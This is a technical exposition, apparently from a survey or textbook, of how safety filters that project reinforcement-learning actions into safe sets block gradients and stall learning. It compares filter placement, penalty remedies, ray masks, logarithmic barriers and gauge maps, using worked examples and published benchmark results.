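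Random steering noise that raises the sum by 1 adds about 169 to the cost of the current epoch, mostly because the cost function penalizes steering effort heavily here. Exploration is therefore worthwhile only if the next epoch lasts more than about 230 steps. The robot's ordinary movements add about 1 to the sum at every step anyway, so waiting is usually better. If the effect of steering were also unknown, waiting would not always help, because with a fixed gain, some models can remain indistinguishable no matter how long the robot drives.

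This calculation still leaves out part of the benefit of more data. Like the program of Umenberger and colleagues, it holds the estimate at 1.2 and counts only the narrower interval. More data would also tend to move the estimate towards the true value of 1, and the gain is as sensitive to the estimate as to the half-width. To include that effect, a layer would have to average over the measurements the robot might collect and differentiate that average with respect to the robot's current actions.

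## Why does learning stall when the safety filter has a gradient?

A policy can stop improving even when the derivative of its safety filter is exact. Take the half-plane $u_1\le1$ again, where the filter changes the proposal $(3,\,0.5)$ to $(1,\,0.5)$. The reward depends only on the executed action:

$$r(\tilde u)=-(\tilde u_1-0.2)^2-(\tilde u_2-0.8)^2$$

The best action, $(0.2,\,0.8)$, lies well inside the safe action set. At the executed action, the gradient of the reward is $(-1.6,\,0.6)$, so lowering the action's first component or raising its second would increase the reward. But the projection removes the gradient's first component, so only $(0,\,0.6)$ reaches the policy.

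Gradient steps then raise the second component from 0.5 to 0.8 and leave the first at 3. The proposal ends at $(3,\,0.8)$ and the executed action at $(1,\,0.8)$. The reward there is $-0.64$, which is 0.64 short of the optimum, but the gradient that reaches the policy is zero, so training stalls even though the computation has no error. Lowering the first component of the proposal by less than 2 has no effect on the robot.

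The same loss of information is harmless if the best action lies beyond the limit. If the reward peaks at $(1.6,\,0.8)$, its gradient at $(1,\,0.5)$ is $(1.2,\,0.6)$. The projection deletes the 1.2, but that component only pushed the action further out of the safe set. Learning ends at $(1,\,0.8)$, the best safe action.

A stall may not be permanent in a real policy network, because the same weights determine the proposals in many states. An update for a state where the proposal is safe can also shift the proposal in the stalled state, though not necessarily in the right direction.

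### How many proposals lead to the same action

Markgraf and colleagues describe exactly which proposals action aliasing merges into one executed action. For a convex safe action set and a point $u_b$ on its boundary, the normal cone contains every direction that points straight out of the set:

$$N(u_b)=\{n:\ n^\top(v-u_b)\le0\ \text{for every safe action }v\}$$

The projection maps every proposal $u_b+n$ to the boundary point $u_b$ when $n$ lies in the normal cone at $u_b$, so all these proposals have the same consequences. The cone is a single ray on a flat edge and a wedge at a corner. For example, if the filter enforces both $u_1\le1$ and $u_2\le1$, the robot executes $(1,\,1)$ for every proposal with both components above 1.

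Curved limits also weaken the part of the gradient that survives. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived the Jacobian for this case:

$$\frac{\partial\tilde u}{\partial u}=Z\left(Z^\top HZ\right)^{-1}Z^\top$$

The columns of $Z$ are the directions along the active limits. $H$ is the identity plus the curvature of each active limit, weighted by its multiplier. For flat limits, $H$ is the identity, so the Jacobian removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the active limits and leaves the rest unchanged. If the safe action set is a disc of radius 1, the limit is curved, and the filter also shrinks the gradient along the edge. It passes on one third of that gradient when the proposed action is 3 units from the centre, and one thirtieth when it is 30 units away.

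Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) gave the zero-gradient problem its usual name in *Escaping from Zero Gradient* and measured it during training. In one task, a policy distributed 150 bikes over five stations that could each hold up to 35. The gradient on the reward side of the projection layer was never zero, but on the policy side it was close to zero for most of the training, and the policy learned almost nothing.

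The shape of the safe action set helps explain this result. The stations have 175 places, so 25 stay empty, and a corner of the set is an allocation with all the empty places at one station. The filter often moves proposals from far outside such a set to a corner or a narrow edge, where little or no gradient gets through. Lin and colleagues expect the problem to be worst early in training, when the network's proposals are likely to be far from the safe action set.

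### Filter in the environment or in the policy

If the safety filter is treated as part of the environment, the reinforcement learning algorithm stays unchanged and its critic $q(x,u)$ scores the actions the policy proposes. If the filter is treated as part of the policy, the critic $q(x,\tilde u)$ scores the executed actions, and the policy update includes the filter's Jacobian.

Aliasing remains even with the filter in the environment. An accurate critic gives the same value to every proposal that leads to the same action. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. In the example, an exact critic has the gradient $(0,\,0.6)$ at the proposal $(3,\,0.5)$. This is the same gradient the policy receives through the Jacobian, so the two methods stall at the same point.

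A neural network critic is never exact, and its errors can produce a useful slope where the true slope is 0. Suppose the critic blurs the reward by averaging over proposals whose first component is up to 0.5 higher or lower. For a proposal with $u_1=1.2$, three tenths of the averaging range lies inside the safe action set, so the critic's slope is $-0.39$ instead of 0. Gradient steps then move the proposal back towards the safe actions. At $u_1=3$ the slope is still 0, because the whole range lies outside the safe set.

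When the filter is part of the policy, errors in the critic cannot restore the lost direction, because the exact Jacobian multiplies the critic's gradient in that direction by zero. Markgraf and colleagues use this to explain why aliasing does more damage when the filter is in the policy.

Gros and colleagues warn that training the critic on executed actions and leaving out the Jacobian generally biases the policy gradient. In the first example the bias happens to help, since the full gradient $(-1.6,\,0.6)$ moves the proposal back into the safe action set. But if the reward peaks at $(1.6,\,0.8)$, the first component of the proposal grows without limit while the executed action stays at the edge. The Jacobian-free shortcut of Li and colleagues has both effects, but more weakly, because it passes on a quarter of the blocked component.

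Another shortcut trains the critic on executed actions but evaluates its gradient at the proposal, where the critic has no training data. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compared this mixture with a critic trained on proposals. On a simulated two-joint arm with a limit on its combined torque, the mixture had an average reward of $-4.65$, against 17.81 for the critic trained on proposals. Several papers, including one by Lin and colleagues, used the mixture as a baseline, which can make a new method look better than it is.

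### When the placement makes no difference

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value function is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. In both cases, each time step runs from the state to the proposed action, then to the executed action, and then to the next state and reward. Any policy that proposes unsafe actions behaves like some safe policy once the filter has corrected its actions. Any safe policy can also run with the filter in the environment, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged.

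The proof assumes that the safe action set is convex, so that each proposal has a unique projection. It compares the best possible policies but does not show that gradient steps find them. In both cases in the example, the optimal reward is 0, but training with exact gradients stalls at $-0.64$.

Training without a filter and adding one afterwards can miss the best safe action. Gros and colleagues make this point for Q-learning, which picks the action with the best estimated value. For example, if the reward is $-(u_1-2)^2-(u_2-u_1)^2$ and the limit is $u_1\le1$, the best action without the limit is $(2,\,2)$. The projection changes it to $(1,\,2)$, with a reward of $-2$, but the best safe action is $(1,\,1)$, with a reward of $-1$. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the best estimated value within the safe action set. Gradient training with the filter in place also finds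 $(1,\,1)$ in this example, because the limit still lets the second component change.

For policies that choose actions at random, the sampled gradient avoids the filter's derivative but raises another difficulty. If the proposals scatter around $u_1=3$, almost all executed actions have a first component of exactly 1. The probability piles up on the boundary, so the executed action has no ordinary density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient is still correct if the algorithm takes the probability of the proposal and the advantage $A$ of the executed action:

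$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid x)\,A(x,\tilde u)\right]$$

An algorithm that uses the executed action for both can fail to learn its task. In an earlier experiment, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (*OptLayer*, 2017) trained a simulated six-joint industrial arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. When the updates used the network's proposals, the arm learned the task without any collisions. When they used the executed actions, it never learned to reach the target.

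For a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance $\sigma^2$, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(u_1-3)/\sigma^2$. Every sample above the limit is executed as 1, so the derivative is $-2/\sigma^2$ for all of them. The update moves the mean towards the safe action set when the advantage is positive and away from it when the advantage is negative, whichever of these samples the policy proposed.

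Some algorithms estimate the advantage from rewards and a critic $v$ that scores only states:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\left(r_{t+l}+\gamma v(x_{t+l+1})-v(x_{t+l})\right)$$

The setting $\lambda$ determines how much weight later steps get. Neither the proposal nor the executed action appears in this estimate, so the estimate is the same whichever of them the algorithm treats as the policy's output. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for such algorithms, the two placements produce identical updates at every training step if they start from the same parameters.

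Aliasing still slows these algorithms down. When the mean is near $u_1=3$, all samples above the limit of 1 lead to the same first component, so only the rewards from samples below 1 contain information about which way to move it. About 2.3 per cent of samples fall below 1 when the standard deviation is 1, and only about 0.003 per cent do when it is 0.5.

### Penalties that restore the missing direction

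The lost direction runs from the executed action to the proposal, and the distance between them is easy to measure. Markgraf and colleagues compare three remedies based on the penalty

$$h(x,u)=w\,\|u-\tilde u\|^2$$

where $w$ is a weight that the engineer chooses. Moving the proposal directly towards the executed action leaves the executed action where it is, so the gradient of the penalty is $2w(u-\tilde u)$. In the example this is $(4w,\,0)$, which acts on exactly the component that the projection blocks. All three remedies leave the filter unchanged, so its hard guarantee stays intact.

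When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract $h$ from the reward. The critic then gives lower values to proposed actions that are further from the safe action set, so it is no longer flat outside that set.

With the filter in the policy, a reward penalty alone doesn't help, because its effect still passes through the Jacobian. A per-sample distance loss avoids this by adding $h$ directly to the policy's loss. With $w=0.5$ and a step size of 0.1, the proposal in the example covers 10 per cent of its remaining distance to the limit at every step. After 50 steps, its first component has fallen from 3 to about 1.01, but the executed action is still $(1,\,0.8)$ and the reward $-0.64$. The distance loss weakens as the proposal approaches the boundary and cannot push it across. Momentum in the optimiser might carry the proposal into the safe action set, where the ordinary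 gradient would lead to the optimum.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a third remedy, a separate penalty critic. It scores proposals by the penalties that follow them, with the training target

$$h(x,u)+\gamma\,q_{\text{pen}}(x',u')$$

where $u'$ is the proposal in the next state. The policy gradient combines both critics:

$$\mathbb E\left[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x)\left(\frac{\partial\tilde u}{\partial u}\,\nabla_{\tilde u}q(x,\tilde u)-\nabla_uq_{\text{pen}}(x,u)\right)\right]$$

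The filter's Jacobian affects only the first term, so the gradient of the penalty reaches the policy in full.

The penalty critic also includes future corrections. Suppose the warehouse robot proposes a safe speed now, but three steps later the filter will reduce its proposal by 2 metres per second. The distance loss for the current step is zero, but with a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty critic already counts $0.9^3\times4w\approx2.9w$, which encourages the policy to slow down early.

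In the paper's illustrations, the penalty critic moves the policy into the interior of the safe action set, while the distance loss moves it only as far as the boundary. Future penalties can't be the whole explanation. The one-step example has none, so an exact penalty critic would equal $h$ and stop at the boundary too. But a neural network blurs the penalty. If it averages over 0.5 on either side, as before, the slope at the boundary is 0.125 with $w=0.5$, which is enough to carry the proposal across. The task critic then leads it to the optimum.

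Markgraf and colleagues also argue that the distance loss breaks the equivalence between the two placements, because it ignores later penalties and so has a different optimum. This claim seems too strong for a policy that can propose any action, because it can propose the best safe actions directly and incur no penalty under any of the three remedies. A penalty can still make the policy more cautious in practice, for example when random exploration near a limit would often trigger the filter.

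### Results on four control tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested both placements with two actor-critic algorithms. TD3 has a deterministic policy and a critic that scores actions, so the placement affects its updates. A2C has a stochastic policy and a critic that scores states.

The policy had to balance a pendulum in one of the four tasks and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane in another. In the energy task, it controlled a building's battery and heat pump to keep the temperature close to a set point and electricity costs low. In the navigation task, it had to steer a simple robot along a short path around three obstacles, at least one of which always lay between the start and the goal. Each method had seven training runs per task, and each trained policy was tested on ten seeds.

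The table shows mean returns for TD3. Returns closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table shows the best result obtained with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Policy, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
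| Energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |

Without a remedy, the filter in the policy did clearly worse on every task except the pendulum. Several of its training runs failed to converge, which lowered the averages and made the results vary widely. Both remedies improved its mean return on all four tasks.

The penalty critic beat the distance loss on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks but did worse in navigation. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difference to where the best actions lie. Balancing usually requires actions in the interior of the safe action set, which are hard to reach when training with the distance loss. In navigation, the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so the best safe action is on the boundary of the set and the simpler distance loss is enough.

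The number of corrections on the quadrotor supports this explanation. At the weights in the table, the filter corrected about 193 proposals per test run with the distance loss, 135 with the penalty critic, and 46 with the reward penalty. The reward penalty also had the best mean return, although its lead over the penalty critic was small compared with the variation between test runs.

In statistical tests, at least one of the two improved versions with the filter in the policy always matched or beat the reward penalty. The comparison somewhat favors the filter in the policy, which had two remedies with four weights each, while the filter in the environment had one remedy. The table also uses the weights with the best reported returns, so every remedy looks a little better than it would with a weight fixed in advance.

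The penalty's weight can matter more than its placement. On the pendulum, raising the reward penalty's weight from 0.1 to 2 lowered the mean return from −13.2 to −45.5, although the filter no longer had to intervene. With the distance loss, the mean return stayed between −8.1 and −8.8 at every weight. In the energy task, a reward penalty with a weight of 1 also eliminated interventions, but the return was −23.1, compared with −16.1 without a penalty. Few interventions can therefore indicate either too much caution or successful learning.

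With A2C and no remedy, the two placements had identical results, as the proof implies. On the pendulum, both had a mean return of −177, and the filter intervened about 170 times per test run. The pendulum has only one action component, so an active limit leaves no free direction. The best reward penalty improved the return to −24.6. The distance loss, which Markgraf and colleagues apply to the mean of the random policy, gave about −7 to −8 at every weight. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty was better, with a return of −50.3 against −58.6 for the distance loss.

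In the navigation task, every remedy made A2C worse. Without any remedy, A2C's return was −19.5, better than TD3's best result of −26.1, so the choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of remedy in this task.

### Earlier evidence and computing time

Pham and colleagues combined a penalty with a safety filter in 2017. Their algorithm first updated the network using the actions it proposed and a reward reduced by the size of the constraint violation. It then updated the network using the executed actions and the original reward. The robot arm reached an average reward of 700 after 3,250 episodes, compared with 4,950 when the algorithm used only the proposed actions and no penalty. Because the method added both the penalty and the update with executed actions, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the penalty. The filter was a differentiable layer, but these experiments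 did not pass gradients through it.

In the benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues, which used TD3 with ten training runs per method, the better placement of the filter depended on the robot. On a simulated running cheetah with a power limit, the average reward was 7,053 with the filter in the policy and 5,826 with it in the environment. On a simulated two-legged walker, it was 2,837 with the filter in the policy and 3,409 with it in the environment. Penalties improved all four results but did not change which placement was better on either robot.

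Lin and colleagues had used the same power limit on the cheetah. Their differentiable projection layer had an average return of 1,399, about half the mixed method's 2,747. In the later benchmark, the layer beat the mixed method by 7,053 to 4,108. Lin and colleagues used DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, and the training settings also differed. The severity of the zero-gradient problem therefore seems to depend heavily on the algorithm and its settings, even when the robot and the limit are the same.

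In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, TD3 training took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long with the filter in the policy as with the filter in the environment. The difference was smallest in navigation, where the filter only has to check whether an action belongs to a given set. In the other tasks, it has to check that all the states the system might reach lie inside a safe set, which makes the optimisation problem larger.

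Kasaura and colleagues could run the differentiable layer on the cheetah only with batches of 16 samples instead of the usual 100. With batches of 100, the filter in the environment reached an average reward of 8,255 without a penalty. The filter in the policy earned less with the smaller batches, even with a penalty.

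## Which safety mappings keep the learning signal?

A distance penalty adds a learning signal from outside the filter, but the filter's own slope is still zero in the blocked direction. Another approach is to replace projection with a mapping whose slope is nonzero even for unsafe proposals, so that changing the proposal always changes the robot's action.

Walter and colleagues judge safety mappings by five properties. A mapping must turn every proposed action into a safe one and have a generalized derivative everywhere, which rules out jumps. Ideally, it is also smooth with a full-rank Jacobian, rarely changes the proposed action, and is quick to compute.

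Some of these properties conflict. A smooth filter that leaves every safe action unchanged can't be safe. Its Jacobian is the identity up to the edge of the safe action set, so a proposal just outside the edge stays outside.

With one action component, an increasing filter can give unsafe proposals some slope only by compressing the safe ones. Suppose the network can propose any value from −4 to 4 and the safe actions run from −1 to 1. The filter's output can rise by at most 2 while the proposal rises by 8, so its average slope is at most 0.25. Projection has slope 1 on safe proposals, which uses the whole rise, so its slope on unsafe proposals is 0. Folding unsafe proposals back into the safe range, for example by mapping 1.2 to 0.8, would avoid the limit on slope but create a kink at the fold.

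### Pulling proposals towards the centre

The ray mask, which Stolz and co-authors proposed in 2024, moves each proposal along a straight line towards the centre $m$ of the safe action set. Let $n$ be the unit vector from the centre towards the proposal. Along this ray, $\rho$ is the distance from the centre to the proposal, $\rho_s$ the distance to the edge of the safe actions, and $\rho_f$ the distance to the edge of everything the network can propose. The robot executes

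$$\tilde u=m+\omega\,\rho_s\,n,\qquad \omega_{\text{linear}}=\frac{\rho}{\rho_f},\qquad \omega_{\text{hyperbolic}}=\frac{\tanh(\rho/\rho_s)}{\tanh(\rho_f/\rho_s)}$$

The factor $\omega$ never exceeds 1, so the action stays in the safe action set if that set contains the whole line from its centre to each edge point, as every convex set does.

The linear version shrinks the full range of proposals evenly onto the safe range. Walter and colleagues add the hyperbolic version to change safe proposals less. The table shows both in the one-dimensional case. Its last column gives the number of plain gradient steps of size 0.1 needed to bring the executed action within 0.05 of the best one, starting from a proposal of 3 with the reward $-(\tilde u-0.2)^2$.

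| Filter | Executed action for 3 | Slope at 3 | Executed action for 0.5 | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | never arrives |
| Linear ray mask | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | about 190 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | 0.996 | 0.01 | 0.46 | about 350 |

With the hyperbolic mask, nearly all the training steps are used to move the proposal from 3 back to 1, where the mask's slope is small. The mask leaves a safe proposal of 0.5 nearly unchanged, but it reduces a safe proposal of 1 to 0.76.

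The linear mask has a slope of one quarter, which slows learning in two ways. It shrinks the gradient that reaches the proposal to a quarter of its size, and any change in the proposal moves the executed action only a quarter as far. A plain gradient step therefore moves the executed action one sixteenth as far as it would without a filter.

The passthrough gradient removes one of these factors. The robot still executes the masked action, but the backward pass replaces the mask's Jacobian with the identity matrix. In the example, this reduces the 190 steps to about 47 and avoids differentiating the mask.

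Walter and colleagues point out that passthrough can lead to the wrong action when the best action is unsafe. Suppose the safe actions form a square with both components between −1 and 1, the network can propose any action in a disc of radius 4, and the reward is minus the squared distance from $(2,\,1)$. The best safe action is $(1,\,1)$, with a reward of −1. With passthrough, training instead settles at $(1,\,0.5)$, where the line from the centre to $(2,\,1)$ crosses the edge of the square, and the reward is −1.25.

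Walter and colleagues prove that when actions have several components, the ray mask's Jacobian has full rank wherever it exists, except in a tiny region around the centre. But full rank doesn't guarantee a balanced gradient. For example, if the safe actions form a disc of radius 1 inside a disc of possible proposals with radius 4, the linear mask divides every proposal by 4 and so shrinks the gradient equally in all directions. For a proposal 3 units from the centre, the hyperbolic mask passes on 1 per cent of the gradient along the ray and 33 per cent of the gradient across it. Updates then mostly turn the action around the centre and hardly move it inwards.

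In this example, the network outputs ordinary action components, and the linear mask shrinks the gradient for those in every direction. Walter and colleagues write that the mask weakens only the component along the ray, which is true in their spherical coordinates, where the mask leaves all angles unchanged.

### Smoothing the limit with a logarithm

Another way to get a slope past the limit is to keep the optimisation problem behind projection and soften its constraints. A logarithmic barrier adds a cost that grows without bound as the action approaches a limit. It is part of the objective, unlike a control barrier function, which restricts how fast the system may approach danger. For linear limits $c_i^\top v\le d_i$, the smoothed projection is

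$$\tilde u=\arg\min_v\ \tfrac12\|v-u\|^2-\varepsilon\sum_i\ln\left(d_i-c_i^\top v\right)$$

where $\varepsilon>0$ is the barrier weight. With $s_i=d_i-c_i^\top\tilde u$ for the remaining distance to limit $i$, setting the derivative to zero gives $\tilde u-u+\varepsilon\sum_i c_i/s_i=0$. Differentiating this equation gives the Jacobian

$$\frac{\partial\tilde u}{\partial u}=\left(I+\varepsilon\sum_i\frac{c_ic_i^\top}{s_i^2}\right)^{-1}$$

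This inverse always exists and has full rank, because the matrix in brackets is the identity plus terms that can only add to it.

For a proposal of 3 and the single limit $u\le1$, the condition becomes $(3-\tilde u)(1-\tilde u)=\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the executed action is 0.951 and the slope is 0.023, compared with an action of 1 and a slope of 0 under projection. Gradient training on the reward from the table would need about 245 steps. In the half-plane $u_1\le1$, the proposal $(3,\,0.5)$ becomes $(0.951,\,0.5)$, and the Jacobian has 0.023 and 1 on its diagonal, so the barrier, unlike the ray masks, preserves the gradient in the free direction.

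The barrier also changes safe proposals. It maps 0.5 to about 0.35, and a robot must propose 10.99 to execute 0.99. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 changes 0.5 only to 0.48, but the slope at a proposal of 3 falls to 0.0025. For proposals far beyond the limit, the slope is roughly $\varepsilon$ divided by the squared distance to the limit, so reducing $\varepsilon$ to preserve safe proposals more accurately also weakens the learning signal from these unsafe ones.

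*Safe Pontryagin Differentiable Programming* (Jin, Mou and Pappas, 2021) applies this idea to entire trajectories. Its controller minimises a cost over many time steps, subject to constraints on states and actions, and training can adjust the cost, dynamics and constraints. The method replaces these constraints with logarithmic terms in the cost and handles constraints on the overall task the same way. The trajectory's derivative is then the solution of a second, simpler control problem. Computing it takes time proportional to the horizon $T$, whereas the paper gives a complexity of $T^2$ or more for general methods that invert the full KKT matrix.

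Jin and colleagues prove that lowering the barrier weight can bring both the trajectory and its gradient as close to the exact ones as desired. They also prove that every intermediate result stays strictly inside the constraints. Both proofs apply to the modelled system, whose dynamics are known or trainable. The formulation has no uncertainty set, so the real robot could still cross a limit if the model is wrong. They demonstrate the method on systems including a quadrotor and a landing rocket.

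### The same device in predictive control

Recent software for differentiable nonlinear predictive control uses the same logarithmic barrier. Interior-point solvers replace the optimality condition $\lambda_is_i=0$ with $\lambda_is_i=\tau$ and gradually lower $\tau$ towards zero. *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Frey, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025) stops lowering $\tau$ at a chosen positive value and differentiates the smoothed solution, which differs from the exact one by an amount of order $\tau$. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the same use of $\tau$, which makes the derivative well defined for all controller settings.

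The main purpose there is to smooth the kinks where limits become active. How much of the learning signal passes a limit depends on $\tau$. At $\tau=0.0001$, the slope for the proposal of 3 would be only 0.000025, too small to help learning much.

A method that handles undefined derivatives doesn't necessarily fix zero derivatives. Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros (2025), in *Differentiable-by-design Nonlinear Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, add terms to the optimization problem that keep its solution close to the current one wherever the solution or its multipliers are not unique. Their substitute derivative equals the true derivative wherever the true derivative exists. For a proposal of 3, the true derivative exists and is zero, so the policy would still stall.

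Zuliani and colleagues trace barrier smoothing back to the mathematician Anthony Fiacco. They note that it is unclear whether the smoothed derivative at a kink converges as the barrier weight goes to zero, and if so, to what. It does converge in the one-dimensional example, because the slope for a proposal exactly at the limit of 1 is 0.5 at every barrier weight, halfway between the slopes on the two sides.

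Frey and colleagues also warn that many solvers approximate the problem's second derivatives, which still leads to the right action but can make its gradient badly wrong. In one of their examples, the gradient computed this way was far from the one they measured by making small changes to the input. They therefore use one solver to find the action and another, with exact second derivatives, to compute the gradient.

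Their implementation in acados, an open-source package for optimal control, solved and differentiated 128 small linear-quadratic problems in 21 milliseconds. The 2018 controller's software, mpc.pytorch, took 102 milliseconds. With tight action limits, acados took 23 milliseconds and mpc.pytorch took 1,793. This second comparison is less certain because the paper states that all solvers reached the same solution, but also that mpc.pytorch fails to converge when limits are active. The acados version runs only on ordinary processors, which suits small onboard computers better than large training runs.

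### Three tasks with and without filters

Walter and colleagues tested projection and the ray masks with short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), an algorithm that backpropagates through a differentiable simulator. SHAC cuts each trajectory into short windows, which limits vanishing and exploding gradients, and a critic estimates the return after each window. With SHAC, the filter was part of the policy. For comparison, they trained PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learn from samples, with the filter in the environment.

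Walter and colleagues used three tasks similar to those of Markgraf and colleagues: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor and managing a household's energy. They ran each combination with ten random seeds. They tuned the algorithms' settings without a filter and then reused those settings with filters, which may put the filters at a disadvantage.

The table shows mean returns, where closer to zero is better. The number in brackets is how many of the ten runs got stuck, meaning they didn't converge in the time allowed. The means leave out these runs, so they can overstate a method's performance.

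| Task | Algorithm | No filter | Projection | Linear ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 (1) | −8 (2) | −8 |
| Pendulum | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Pendulum | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Quadrotor | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Energy | SHAC | −114,164 (1) | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| Energy | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
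| Energy | PPO | −2,739 (2) | −2,293 (3) | −339,006 |

Projection hurt SHAC on the quadrotor, as expected for a task whose best actions usually lie well inside the safe action set. It roughly doubled the loss compared with training without a filter, and the ray mask removed about half of that increase. However, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (−394 to −265 for projection and −307 to −197 for the mask).

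SHAC also learned more slowly with either filter. On the quadrotor, it came within 5 per cent of its final return after about 20,000 steps without a filter, 46,000 with projection and 67,000 with the ray mask.

Walter and colleagues conclude that SHAC keeps its advantage over the sampling algorithms on the balancing tasks when a filter is used. The quadrotor results with the ray mask clearly support this, but with projection, SHAC and SAC were practically equal, at −333 and −338. On the pendulum, PPO came within a few points of SHAC with both filters.

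In the energy task, the ray mask cut SHAC's loss by a factor of 13 compared with training without a filter. Walter and colleagues suggest that the smaller gradients stabilised learning in this noisy task. If so, the mask may have helped mainly by shortening the update steps, and a lower learning rate without a filter might have had a similar effect. The same mask made PPO's loss more than 100 times larger, so an engineer has to consider the algorithm when choosing a mapping.

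### Modified filters and stuck runs

For SHAC, Walter and colleagues also tested a distance penalty, the passthrough gradient and the hyperbolic mask. The next table gives the number of stuck runs out of ten.

| Filter | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Projection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection with distance penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear ray mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
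| Linear ray mask with distance penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear ray mask with passthrough | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask with distance penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two pendulum runs with projection got stuck, which Walter and colleagues attribute to the blocked gradient. But one run without any filter also got stuck, and ten seeds are too few to tell whether projection makes this more likely.

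The evidence against passthrough is somewhat stronger: 5 of 30 runs got stuck with it, and none did with the plain linear mask. If both were equally reliable, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in twenty. Walter and colleagues attribute the stuck runs in the balancing task to the larger steps that passthrough causes, and those in the energy task to the best actions being unsafe. On the quadrotor, passthrough still closed the gap to training without a filter.

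Projection with a distance penalty performed about as well as training without a filter, which weakens the case for replacing projection. Training with the plain hyperbolic mask produced clearly worse policies than projection on the balancing tasks, probably because the mask's slope is very small for unsafe proposals. With a distance penalty, the mask gave the best results of all the filters on the quadrotor, but one very slow run worsened its average on the pendulum.

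### The cost of finding a centre

The ray mask's formula takes almost no time to compute, but finding the centre of the safe action set can take much longer. If the set comes from limits on the state, its centre is unknown, and the filter has to fit a large zonotope inside the set at every step. On the pendulum, SHAC took 5.1 times as long with projection as without a filter, and 9.9 times as long with the ray mask. PPO and SAC slowed down by similar factors. If the engineer specifies the safe action set directly as a zonotope, the centre is known and the mask is much faster to compute.

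Walter and colleagues also tried a centre that takes less computation to find. They projected the unsafe proposal onto the safe action set, continued in the same direction to the opposite edge, and took the midpoint. Because this works only for unsafe proposals, the filter left safe ones unchanged. SHAC's return fell from −251 to −432 on the quadrotor and from −8,793 to −79,594 in the energy task. They conclude that a smooth mapping matters more for learning than intervening rarely.

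The one-dimensional case suggests a more specific reason. If the linear mask applies only to unsafe proposals, a proposal of 0.99 stays at 0.99, but one of 1.01 becomes about 0.25. This jump at the edge of the safe range means the filter lacks a required property as well as smoothness, which is optional.

A gauge map doesn't have to search for a centre. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, start from a linear robust controller $Kx$ that keeps the state in a safe region despite any disturbance within a known bound. Its action lies inside the safe action set, so it can serve as the centre. The network outputs a vector $v$ whose components lie between −1 and 1. If the linear inequalities $F_i^\top w\le g_i$ describe the safe actions measured from $Kx$, the policy is

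$$\tilde u=Kx+\frac{\|v\|_\infty}{\gamma(v)}\,v,\qquad \gamma(v)=\max_i\frac{F_i^\top v}{g_i}$$

where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute component of $v$. The gauge $\gamma(v)$ is the factor by which the set would have to grow or shrink for $v$ to lie exactly on its edge. At $v=0$, the robot simply executes $Kx$.

Suppose the safe actions run from −1 to 1 and the robust controller chooses 0.6. An output of 0.75 moves the action three quarters of the way from 0.6 to 1, so the robot executes 0.9. An output of −0.75 moves it three quarters of the way from 0.6 to −1, so the robot executes −0.6. Each output leads to a different safe action, so there is no action aliasing, and every safe action is reachable. The slope is 0.4 above the controller's action and 1.6 below it, with a kink where the two meet. According to the paper's theorem, the policy is differentiable, but the proof provides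 only a generalized derivative at such points.

Tabas and Zhang tested the gauge map in a simulated power grid with three generators, three controllable energy sources and three loads that changed at random. They trained the policy with DDPG for 200 episodes of 100 steps. The trained policy had a lower cost than the linear controller and kept the generators' angles within the limit of 0.1 radians. A network trained with a penalty for violations instead of the gauge map eventually stayed within the limit during training but exceeded it in a test. The experiment didn't include projection, so it doesn't show how much the gauge map improves the learning signal.

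Part of the difficulty also moves into the network's last layer, which usually applies a function such as the hyperbolic tangent to keep outputs between −1 and 1. At an input of 3, the hyperbolic tangent and the hyperbolic ray mask both have a slope of about 0.01.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also avoids a solver. It uses a learned safety critic and, in one version, the derivatives of a physics simulator to reduce its safety condition to one linear limit on the action. It then projects the action onto that limit with a closed-form formula, which still blocks the part of the gradient that points across the limit.

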